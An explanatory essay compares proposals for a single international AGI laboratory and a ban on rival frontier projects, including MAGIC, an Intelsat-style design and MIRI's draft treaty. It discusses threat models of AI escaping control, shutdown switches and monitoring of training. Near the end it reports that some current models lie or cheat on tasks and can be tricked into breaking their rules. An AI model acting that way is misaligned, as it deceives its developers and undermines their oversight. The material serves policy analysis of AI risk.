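# Could an international AGI laboratory and a ban on unsanctioned projects sharply lower catastrophic risk from AI?

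## What is proposed and what the claim about risk means

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the world's most capable AI systems and compete to build the next ones first. Many researchers think that such systems could eventually cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Most efforts to prevent this are technical, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, studying their inner workings and looking for training methods that make them behave as intended. Some researchers, campaigners and executives argue that political action could do more, because the chance of catastrophe depends heavily on who may build the most advanced AI and how much pressure they face from rivals, and states could change both.

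The proposal is that states build the most advanced AI together in one jointly owned laboratory and forbid everyone else to build it. The policy paper *Taking control* (2023) proposes both a single international project and a worldwide cap on computing power, so that the project can do its research without a race. Andrea Miotti, whose non-profit ControlAI has shared a draft bill with US congressional offices, wants the prohibition. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti argues that merely slowing the companies down would leave the threat of extinction unchanged.

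### The terms of the claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, though not all writers use the word this way. Miotti describes it as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. If superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition, little more argument is needed for a ban. Someone who defines it by ability alone, as Singh does in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, can still ask whether people might learn to control it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and the work of building them.

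A present-day AI model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, computers run the model on huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One proposed legal limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take about 32 years on a chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second, or about twelve days on a thousand such chips. Once training is finished, the weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies that file has the model.

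That difference explains why most proposals limit compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and hard to control. They add that chips are physical objects that come from a few suppliers and, at frontier scale, fill large data centres that use a lot of power.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Testing can uncover misalignment, but Singh notes that it cannot prove every serious problem is gone. Catastrophic risk, in the broad sense, is the chance that AI kills a large share of humanity or permanently takes control from it. Some authors count only extinction, so two people can give different estimates because they define the risk differently.

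Conditional risk is the estimated chance of catastrophe if a stated policy is in force. It is the quantity behind most claims that a laboratory or a ban would "sharply lower" risk, and it is easy to misread. Write R₁ for the risk with the policy in force, R₀ for the risk without it, and p for the chance that states adopt the policy and keep to it. The overall risk is then

p × R₁ + (1 − p) × R₀.

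If, to use invented numbers, the risk of catastrophe is 20% without the policy (R₀) and 5% with it (R₁), the policy would reduce risk by 15 percentage points. But a campaign that raises the probability of adoption, p, from zero to 10% would reduce expected risk by only 1.5 points. A technical advance that lowered R₀ to 17%, and that companies adopted voluntarily, would reduce it by three. Someone can therefore believe that an international laboratory would be the best possible arrangement and still think that the next hour of work should go into technical research.

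A failed attempt may also change R₀, raising it if the attempt leads projects to operate in secret or lowering it if useful inspection remains in place. And a world in which Washington and Beijing agree to share a laboratory is probably already calmer, so part of the gap between R₀ and R₁ may be due to that calm rather than to the laboratory.

The proposal involves technical research as well as politics, since the laboratory in *Taking control* would work on how to control advanced AI. If that research fails, a shared laboratory would have the same unsolved problem that the companies had, although it may have more freedom to wait.

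### CERN, and what people mean by a "CERN for AI"

The laboratory proposals are usually named after CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research. According to Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look*, the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a multinational laboratory at a conference in Lausanne in December 1949. Twelve states signed the founding convention in Paris on 1 July 1953, and according to CERN (2014), it took effect on 29 September 1954, nearly five years after de Broglie's proposal. The founders had a strategic motive as well as a scientific one. They pooled their resources because no European country alone could match the United States or the Soviet Union in nuclear physics, according to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*.

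CERN now has 25 member states, a main site outside Geneva and a budget of about 1.5 billion Swiss francs a year. According to the policy institute Chatham House, each member sends two delegates to CERN's council and has one vote, and the council normally decides by simple majority. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* confines CERN to research of a "pure scientific and fundamental character", bars it from military work and requires it to make its results generally available.

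CERN is an attractive model because it shows that states can jointly own a laboratory, pay for machines that none of them would have built alone, and keep it running for seventy years. Chatham House reports that advocates of an AI version hope for research free of the profit motive and for safety tools that companies undersupply.

Beyond that they agree on little. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) reviewed the proposals, found many overlapping and competing descriptions of what such a body would do, and sorted them into five organisational concepts. A few examples (these are not RAND's categories) give an idea of the spread:

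- The psychologist Gary Marcus, whom *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) credits with the call for a CERN for AI, wanted large-scale basic research with globally shared results.
- The International Center for Future Generations, in *Building CERN for AI*, describes a European institution for trustworthy AI that would also revive the continent's technology industry. Its final report, *CERN for AI*, asks for €30–35 billion over three years to secure computing power, which is six or seven times CERN's whole budget, year for year.
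- Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, would merge existing frontier efforts into one highly secure project, a plan that Brundage sets out in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*.
- The mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos uses the name for an institutional response by scientists to AI's arrival in their own work (Koukoulopoulos (2026), in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, was reacting to OpenAI's announcement of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem).

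Only Brundage's version would directly change how many groups are building frontier AI. A politician or laboratory head who "supports a CERN for AI" could want fewer frontier developers, one more, or the same number with better safety research.

RAND says there is no settled view of the form, function or purpose of a CERN for AI, so it proposes comparing the concepts with Porter's five forces, a test from business strategy. An analyst asks how strong the existing rivals are, how easily new ones can enter, what substitutes customers could turn to, and how much bargaining power suppliers and customers hold. RAND concludes that the test can help show which concept would deliver the most value and what coordination problems stand in its way.

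A laboratory that has to compete with companies does poorly on this test. Chatham House warns that it would be unlikely to control the most capable systems. It would depend on companies for information about those systems, bid against them for researchers and need specialised chips that are in short supply. A legal ban on other frontier work, if it held, would remove both rivals and new entrants, leaving suppliers as the main concern. The laboratory's value therefore depends a good deal on whether a ban comes with it.

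### Where the analogy fails

Particle physics had no customers, so the founders of CERN did not have to buy out or shut down an industry. Frontier AI, by contrast, is a commercial product, and private companies hold the models, the data and the engineering knowledge.

CERN could also renounce military work without giving up much of its science. That would be much harder for an AI laboratory, since the same general-purpose system that helps a chemist may help a weapons designer. Governments know this, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes a 2024 report in which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to the US Congress, urges a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI first.

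Unlike the Large Hadron Collider, an AI model can be stolen by copying its weights. The same paper cites a RAND finding that, without government help, developers may be unable to stop well-resourced states from doing this. CERN's openness, its best-loved feature, would therefore be a hazard in an AGI laboratory. If the laboratory published everything, as CERN's convention requires of its research, it would help the projects that a ban is meant to prevent. For this reason, the proposals that aim at safety tend towards guarded facilities, and in that respect look more like a weapons laboratory than like CERN.

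Membership is also a problem. European states founded CERN to keep up with the United States and the Soviet Union. Some European plans for an AI laboratory copy that arrangement, but such a laboratory would leave out the United States and China, where most frontier developers are.

The most important difference between CERN and the proposed laboratory is that CERN did not come with a ban on other projects. It controls access to its own machines, but no treaty stops another country from building a bigger collider. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) cites CERN's exclusive access to its facilities in arguing for an exclusive AI laboratory, but controlling your own equipment does not give you the right to forbid others from using theirs. The closer precedents for such a ban are nuclear, such as the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the Atomic Development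 Authority, which governments discussed after the Second World War but never created.

### Two levers, four combinations

The laboratory and the ban are separate measures, and states could adopt either one alone. An international laboratory, in the strict sense, is a body owned by several states that itself develops advanced AI. Exclusivity is the rule that only this laboratory may develop AI above a set limit. An unsanctioned or rogue project is frontier development that an agreement forbids, whether a company, a state or a secret group runs it. A halt stops frontier development everywhere until stated conditions are met. Verification is how parties check that others comply, and every version of the ban needs it.

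MAGIC combines an international laboratory with a ban, since it would be the only place in the world where advanced AI development is legal. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has no laboratory. It would limit both training compute and the research that would make superintelligence easier to build. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes, among other bodies, an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN. The project would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models while companies continued their own AI development. The American commission's crash programme includes neither an international laboratory nor a ban.

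| Combination | Example | Who may build frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with ban | *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* | The international laboratory alone |
| Ban alone | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Nobody, above the agreed limits |
| Laboratory or inspectorate without ban | The AI Safety Project of Ho and colleagues | Companies and states, with shared safety research beside them |
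| Neither | The national AGI programme quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* | Whoever can, with one state trying to be first |

The third row covers a wide range of proposals. It includes Ho and colleagues' project, which would study safety and need not train frontier models, so it is a laboratory only in a loose sense. It also includes inspectorates, such as the global watchdog that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is campaigning for, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026). Brundage's merger does not fit neatly into either the first row or the third. Merging the current leaders removes today's rivals, but preventing new ones requires a ban.

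People who care about the same risk disagree about whether either measure is worth pursuing without the other. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* would support a joint laboratory if the plan also included a pause and brought the leading companies into one project. Its author sees no such plan on offer and would rather push for an inspectorate modeled on the IAEA.

### The routes to catastrophe

"Catastrophic risk" covers several different dangers. In a 2026 paper, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others trace them to a common source, the automation of AI research. AI systems could help build better successors, which would speed up the work again, until years of progress fit into months. The researchers acknowledge that hardware limits, diminishing returns or the difficulty of full automation could prevent this. If it does happen, they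 fear AI-assisted pandemics and cyberattacks, systems that permanently escape human control, and a small lead that grows into a decisive advantage for one company or state, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Even the prospect of such an advantage could set off an international conflict.

The laboratory and the ban both aim most directly at preventing loss of control. A laboratory without rivals could delay a dangerous training run without handing the lead to someone less careful, and could put the best safety researchers on one problem. Without the ban, the laboratory would be one more competitor. A ban alone would work more simply, by keeping anyone from building a system that might escape. How well either would work is uncertain. Ho and colleagues rated institutional functions for their contribution to safe development,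 and gave both joint frontier development and compliance monitoring a "maybe".

Misuse is harder to address. A ban on frontier training prevents the development of stronger models, but it does not remove those already in circulation. Sastry and colleagues also note that any control based on chips is limited because some narrow models are dangerous despite needing little compute. A laboratory would try to limit misuse by guarding its model weights and deciding who may use its systems and for what purposes.

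The ban and its verification, more than the laboratory, would reduce the risk of war between powers, because a state that can see that its rival is not about to gain a decisive advantage has less reason to strike first. Ho and colleagues rated safety research a "no" as a way of managing geopolitical risk, joint development of frontier AI a "maybe", and both monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips a "yes". These are the judgments of one group of experts in 2023, but they suggest that a purely scientific CERN for AI would not address the risk of war.

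The last route is the seizure of power by a few people, whether a company's leadership, a government or a faction inside one. Joint ownership is supposed to prevent this by giving no single member control of the laboratory, and a ban is supposed to prevent it by denying outsiders the lead they would need. But exclusivity also puts the world's strongest systems in one place under one management, and Sastry and colleagues list centralised power among the dangers of governing AI through compute. A badly governed laboratory could therefore make a seizure of power more likely. A ban alone would not concentrate the systems in this way, although the body enforcing it would need considerable powers of its own.

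## One international laboratory, and a ban on every other frontier project

The case for combining a shared laboratory with a ban starts from competition. A company or government that fears losing a race has reason to cut testing short and to train its next model before anyone understands the last one. As a chain of steps, the argument is:

1. Developers who race take less care than they would if they had time.
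2. A developer without rivals does not have to race.
3. A ban on frontier training elsewhere keeps rivals from appearing.
4. The laboratory spends the time this gives it on safety research.
5. The research succeeds, or the laboratory declines to build what it cannot control.

Supporters do argue for the claim about racing. Safer designs are usually less capable, a loss known as the "safety tax". Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis argue in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that a competitive market will therefore favour unsafe systems, since more computing power and a direct internet connection make a system both more useful and harder to contain. In *Taking control*, Miotti adds that under the companies' 2023 safety policies, a company could set its own commitments aside if it thought a competitor was creating unacceptable risk. The company alone made that judgement, so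 its commitments could lapse when the race was most dangerous.

A lone developer can, almost by definition, take its time, provided nothing else hurries it. But member governments that have paid for the laboratory may want returns, and a state that suspects a secret project abroad will feel much the same pressure as it would from an open one.

The proposal assumes that the ban would work. Hausenloy and colleagues decline to work out how states would legislate for it or enforce it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that enforcement gets harder if dangerous capabilities come to need less computing power, because more people could then break the rules. The proposal also assumes that the laboratory would spend its extra time on safety, which a charter can require but cannot guarantee.

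Nobody has shown that the research would succeed, either. Miotti concedes that AI experts do not know how to demonstrate that an advanced system is safe, and Hausenloy and colleagues claim only a "theoretical possibility" of building powerful systems with clear limits. If the research failed, a laboratory that kept its promise would still not build, and the arrangement would amount to a halt in development while research continued.

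Another argument for a single facility concerns supervision during training. Many governance proposals rely on testing a model after training. Hausenloy and colleagues think this is too late, because a system might improve rapidly while it is being trained. They want people to monitor training as it happens and be able to abort it, and they note that states regulate biological weapons without waiting for someone to make them. But this argument supports close supervision more than it supports a monopoly. Inspectors could in principle watch training runs at five companies, although watching one site would be easier.

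### MAGIC

In October 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a consortium that would be exclusive, focused on safety, highly secure and collectively supported by its member states.

To keep the laboratory exclusive, training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be banned everywhere else in the world. The paper also suggests a lower threshold, above which national authorities would monitor and audit training runs but not forbid them. Signatory governments would order cloud-computing companies to refuse runs above the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. According to the paper, this should need no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of the jobs they run.

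That would work for developers who rent their chips, but for those who own them, the plan relies on controlling hardware. Members would keep a directory of advanced chips and restrict exports of chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to any state that stayed out or broke the rules. This looked manageable in 2023, when the compute researcher Lennart Heim estimated that fewer than a hundred actors, and probably about thirty, could gather enough chips to train a state-of-the-art model.

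Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the largest training runs at about 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times MAGIC's limit. In 2023 the limit would have stopped companies from going much further, but now it would stop them from training replacements for products they already sell. Hausenloy and colleagues also want the limit to fall over time, since better algorithms extract more capability from the same computing power. Each year of delay therefore means that the limit would prohibit more of what the industry already does.

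Most AI work would stay legal. The paper gives medical imaging and fraud detection as examples of narrow systems that could continue. In practice the dividing line is computing power, not narrowness, so a general-purpose chatbot trained with 10²³ FLOP would be lawful and a very large model for drug design might not be. The authors do not deny that people could misuse the smaller models, but they consider those models largely controllable because they act under human supervision, a judgment about the AI of 2023.

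Inside the laboratory, researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, then among the largest. They would look for designs that people could understand and that had known limits, instead of scaling these models up, and try to match existing capabilities with something provably safe. They would move to more capable models slowly, and only after succeeding at this. If they could not prove safety, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

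One candidate is "cognitive emulation", which tries to make a system predictable by having it imitate human reasoning. The authors admit there is little evidence so far that such designs work. They also warn that the research could produce a method for getting today's capability out of a much smaller model, which, if it leaked, could make the largest models far more powerful. The laboratory would therefore vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states.

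Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme. The computers would be disconnected from the internet. Researchers would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and have their private lives monitored. Anyone who disclosed secrets could go to prison, and staff could not take similar jobs after leaving. The paper suggests Singapore as a site because it is stable and on good terms with both Washington and Beijing. The authors accept that this much secrecy may slow safety research, which benefits from many groups trying different things. As a compromise, they mention a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though this would be harder to secure.

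The collective part is meant to give countries a reason to join. The United States and China might lead an initial coalition, which would have to promise early on that every other country could take part. Signatories would first share scientific results from narrow systems, such as medical discoveries or successors to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Sharing these with one more country costs almost nothing. If general-purpose systems later proved safe, members would also divide the much larger economic gains. But a laboratory open to researchers from every member state is hard to keep secure, so Hausenloy and colleagues suggest wide membership of the moratorium and narrow access to the most advanced research. Most signatories would therefore give up frontier AI in exchange for a share of results they did not help produce.

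The authors do not address whether the plan is politically feasible or what laws would enforce it. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries with most of the world's advanced AI would impose national moratoria, which could grow into a treaty and then into the consortium. Their precedents are encouraging, but those cases were easier. For example, when the Montreal Protocol phased out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, industry had a substitute to sell, whereas a company that gives up frontier AI has no equivalent product.

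### The companion report

*Taking control*, which Miotti wrote for the first international AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in November 2023, describes in more detail how the consortium would regulate everyone else. MAGIC would set two limits on training compute. Only MAGIC could train models above the higher limit, initially 10²⁴ FLOP. Between the two limits, companies could train a model if they first convinced a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Below the lower limit, they could train models without restriction.

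This would make MAGIC both the only frontier developer and the body that decides what counts as frontier. The setting matters a great deal. If the limit is too high, someone may build AGI outside the laboratory, and if it is too low, it blocks harmless work. (The report has these the wrong way round, apparently by a slip.)

For the regulated band, Miotti wants companies to bear the burden of proof, as operators of nuclear plants do. For example, a company might have to show that it can make its model forget a given fact, that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that bypassing its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. No one yet knows how to prove convincingly that a model is safe, so an honest regulator might have to refuse most applications, and the regulated band would then differ little from the prohibited one.

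MAGIC would also maintain an emergency procedure that the report calls a kill switch. Officials would monitor developers for signs of danger, raise an alarm if risk passed an agreed level, and then tell the developer or its cloud provider to stop a training run or withdraw a model from use. They would rehearse the procedure every few months. In one suggested drill, the government would contact OpenAI and have it take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Governments could set up this procedure without a laboratory or a ban.

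The plan gave most of the leading AI powers only a year to sign a treaty. One major country would adopt a national cap and an emergency procedure and then draft the treaty, which a second summit would consider after six months. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) supplied a draft with whistleblower protections and a commitment to negotiate an enforcement agency. No treaty had been signed when the year ended in November 2024.

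### Related plans

MAGIC drew on an argument that was already public. In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth, who later chaired the British government's AI taskforce, published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slower race to what he called "God-like AI". Miotti quotes him as saying it felt wrong that a few private companies could make decisions affecting all life on Earth without democratic oversight. Joint ownership addresses both that complaint and the danger of accidents.

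Other authors have proposed similar structures. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe a treaty proposal by Tolga Bilge under which only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory may develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and no one, including the laboratory, may exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. Under the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, a joint laboratory would handle "very high-risk" AI, and states would prohibit anything riskier until adequate safeguards existed. The convention sorts systems by risk instead of computing power. Risk is closer to what people care about, but it is much harder to measure before a model exists.

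Miotti and Bilge then worked with Dave Kasten and James Newport on *A Narrow Path* (2024), a three-phase plan published by ControlAI. Countries first pass laws meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They then create international institutions strong enough to survive rogue projects and rivalry between states. In the last phase, they turn to the science of building transformative AI under human control. The laboratory was the centrepiece of MAGIC, but *A Narrow Path* starts with the prohibition and leaves cooperative research until last. ControlAI has since moved further in that direction with *The Direct Institutional Plan*, which concentrates on national laws against superintelligence, to be followed by a treaty.

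Two readers of *A Narrow Path* raised points on the forum LessWrong that matter for every plan of this kind. One argued that monitoring large data centres does little to stop progress in algorithms, which requires far less equipment. The other summed up the plan as a joint project with a ban on competitors, and suggested that its laboratory, GUARD, should sell shares and subscriptions to give industry a reason to accept it. The most detailed recent proposal is built around that second idea.

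### How Intelsat ran satellite communications

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, was an intergovernmental body that owned and ran the first global system of communications satellites. The philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, tell its history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

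In 1961 the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. President Kennedy wanted a quick success that would also win friends in developing countries. Without government intervention, AT&T, the telephone company, would probably have built its own system of medium-altitude satellites that mainly served rich countries. Congress instead created a private company, COMSAT, in August 1962 and told it to build a global system with other nations. Two years later the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that founded Intelsat. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

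Members put in capital, paid for the service they used and received a return on their investment. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. Each member's share of the votes depended on its use of the system, estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States had 60.1% at the start and never less than 50.5%, but on fourteen kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5% from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so their support would then be enough, and the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. Members took most decisions unanimously.

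The allies accepted American dominance because it was temporary. The interim agreements committed everyone to negotiate permanent ones, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, and began moving management from COMSAT to Intelsat. The United States had given up long-term control in exchange for speed and control of the early choices, such as which type of satellite to build.

MacAskill and Hadshar think Intelsat is a useful precedent for AGI because its technology was commercially valuable and strategically important, as AGI would be, while CERN produces scientific knowledge. Forethought has elsewhere described the idea as treating AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of as a weapon or a science project. The voting rules also matter, since the United States seems very unlikely to bring the world's leading AI industry into a body where small countries can outvote large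 ones, as they can at CERN. Intelsat was also set up faster than CERN, with only two years between the American law and a signed agreement. But MacAskill and Hadshar do not claim that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project, and they leave open whether an international AGI project is desirable at all.

They acknowledge several differences from the satellite case. AGI has far greater military uses, which would make Washington slower to share it. Governments paid for much of the early work on satellites, whereas private companies lead in AI and own nearly all the specialised chips. The United States also depends more on its allies than it did in the 1960s, because no one can currently replace what the Dutch firm ASML and the Taiwanese firm TSMC supply to the chip industry. That gives the allies more bargaining power, which could make a deal fairer but the negotiations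 longer.

Intelsat's history is least reassuring on exclusivity. It had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. The interim agreements disallowed regional systems, the American government banned launches of rival communications satellites from its territory, and Europe had no launcher until 1979. But the Soviet Union set up a small competitor in 1971, and Intelsat's members soon wanted separate systems. Canada launched a domestic satellite in 1972, France and Germany launched a regional one in 1974, and in 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat directly. Its members privatised it in 2001. This erosion was harmless for a telephone service and probably good for customers, but a monopoly meant to prevent a dangerous race would fail if its members started rival projects.

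### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill based a design for an international project on this precedent in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI more demandingly than most people do, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The project would build AGI and then superintelligence. He thinks most of the benefit comes from giving the project a monopoly, by law or in practice, and from ensuring that the leading country cannot use it to become a dictatorship.

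The nine founding members would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence, and four countries that matter to the supply of chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan would not be a founder, despite its importance to chipmaking, because including it would make China less likely to join. Other countries, including China, and companies worth more than a trillion dollars could buy in later. MacAskill admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but doubts that anything broader is feasible.

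The project would contract its work to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, instead of hiring a large scientific staff of its own. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that no one could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures are meant chiefly to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once AGI exists.

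How strict the ban would be is unclear. In MacAskill's summary, members agree to "ban all frontier training runs outside of the project". But the draft treaty at the end of the note would let a member train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approves and inspectors can verify that the model is not gaining the ability to automate AI research to a meaningful degree. The treaty text therefore describes a licensing system, and its threshold is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's.

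MacAskill explains the reason for the milder version in a companion note, Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. He says earlier proposals, including his own, neglected the value of speeding up helpful kinds of AI. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) gives forecasting and ethical deliberation as examples. If companies could keep building these, they would have less reason to fight the plan, and states would have less reason to race. MacAskill is unsure whether this is technically possible. The doubt is serious because a general system that is good at reasoning and programming may also be good at AI research, even if nobody intended it.

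Countries outside the project would count as "in good standing" if they verifiably stayed below the limit and did not attack members. They would then get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a share of its profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The rest would lose all AI-related trade.

### Who could outvote whom

Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. The remaining 23% would be sold in stages, with voting rights only for states. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the vote and, according to MacAskill's summary, the consent of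 two-thirds of the founders.

With 52% of the vote, the United States could veto any major decision, since everyone else together has only 48%. The eight other founders have 15%, far less than the third they would need to block something that the United States and the other shareholders wanted. The second requirement, the head count, protects them because any four of the nine founders can block a decision. The draft treaty omits the head count and requires only two-thirds of the vote.

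Selling shares to companies could also let the United States take every major decision alone. Company shares carry no votes, so if companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the American 52% would be 67.5% of that. The treaty could prevent this by fixing the American vote at 52% however much companies bought. Drafters could easily make that change, and MacAskill expects many of his details to be wrong, but the problem shows how much the protection against a single dominant country depends on a few lines of text.

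The arrangement would be provisional, and members would have to negotiate a permanent one within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. When Intelsat's members negotiated their permanent arrangement, the allies gained influence because their technology was catching up. But a country that controlled most of an AGI project might be in a stronger position after five years, and MacAskill and Hadshar note that the United States would be less willing to make the same trade if it expected its dominance to grow.

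### Why Washington might join

The plan needs the United States more than any other country, so MacAskill spends much of his note on why it might take part. Partner countries would share the cost, and he thinks the largest training run could cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. They would bring researchers who might otherwise refuse to help one country dominate the rest, and some Americans might be more willing to work for an international project than a national one. The partners could also guarantee supplies of chips and chipmaking machines, and perhaps agree to sell the most advanced ones to nobody else.

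The allies could also put pressure on the United States by withholding chipmaking equipment, threatening to supply China, closing their markets to American AI or starting a rival project, an "Airbus for AGI". MacAskill even lists cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. He concedes that such threats look far-fetched today, but argues that they would seem less so to governments that believed another country was about to gain permanent superiority. He adds that the threats need not be very credible, because the United States would give up little under the plan. It would run the project from day to day, and its partners would have a real say in only a few decisions.

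This makes the proposal unusually realistic about American interests, but it depends on leaders expecting an intelligence explosion, with years of progress compressed into months, and most politicians do not expect one. An international project is more likely if they come to expect it, but MacAskill thinks they are more likely to expect AI to matter as much as electricity. He presents the design mainly as something to have ready in case political opinion changes suddenly. Forethought published the work unfinished, warning that it does not currently plan to take most of it further.

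Belfield proposes a more gradual approach to a similar arrangement. His American-led partnership of allied governments and companies would begin with a pilot project, increase investment if the pilot went well, later absorb the remaining projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. The ban would follow the laboratory's success, so for some years the laboratory would compete with other frontier projects.

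### The two designs compared

| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Open to all states, ideally with both the United States and China among the first | Nine founders led by the United States; other states, including China, and large companies may buy in |
| Who builds the models | The consortium's own researchers | Companies under contract |
| Frontier training by others | Illegal above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned in the summary; allowed above 10²⁷ FLOP with approval and oversight in the draft treaty |
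| Pace | Match existing capabilities safely, then expand slowly | Train larger models than anyone else, then slow down at crucial points |
| Votes | No rule proposed | 52% for the United States; two-thirds for major decisions |
| Main safeguards | Isolated site, vetted staff, compartments | Weights split among founders, shared shutdown switches, half the computing power outside the United States |
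| Benefits | Shared among signatories | Profits in proportion to investment, with 10% of equity for countries in good standing |
| Left unresolved | Political feasibility and the law of enforcement | Whether splitting weights and restricting AI-research ability are technically possible |

The two proposals differ most on pace. MAGIC would gain time by keeping its researchers near the present level of capability until they can prove that the next step is safe, which works only if nobody else is advancing. Intelsat for AGI would gain time by getting ahead of other projects. MacAskill accepts that his project would make AGI arrive sooner, but says he would "gladly trade" that for developers who could stop and start, because even a pause of a few months during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable.

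How long a project's lead lasts depends on how fast others catch up. If rivals tripled the size of their largest training run every year (an invented rate), a project with three times their computing power would be one year ahead, and a project with ten times as much would be about two years ahead. A stolen model or a better algorithm could erase that lead in a day. Building faster to gain a lead would help only if rivals evaded the ban, and it would leave people fewer years to learn how to control what the project builds.

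Miotti and MacAskill would also judge the same laboratory differently. MacAskill's draft treaty requires the project to follow a responsible scaling policy, in which tests of a model's abilities determine what precautions its developer must take. Miotti rejects such policies because they treat a model as safe until tests show otherwise. Some of Miotti's objections no longer apply when a treaty binds a single developer to the policy, since the developer cannot use competition as an excuse to abandon it and governments can enforce it. The objection to the tests themselves still applies, because a monopoly will miss a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for, just as a company would.

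## A ban on superintelligence with no laboratory

If an international laboratory could overlook a dangerous ability as easily as a company could, perhaps nobody should build superintelligence until people know how to control it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for about two decades, takes this position. Two of its researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction.

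Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI's Technical Governance Team wrote the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* to stop this. Their case for it does not require the certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. Many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and the team argues that this alone would justify a halt, since governments already take strict precautions against far smaller risks, for example in the nuclear industry.

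### Why no laboratory would be exempt

Training sets a model's weights automatically, so developers cannot write a goal into the model by hand, and nobody can say with certainty why it made a particular choice. The MIRI team notes that users can still trick current models into breaking their rules, and that some models lie or cheat on tasks although their developers try to prevent it. The team expects such behavior to be much harder to prevent in systems more capable than people, where a failure might be irreversible. According to the team, nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values, so a shared laboratory would start with no more knowledge of how to do it than a company has.

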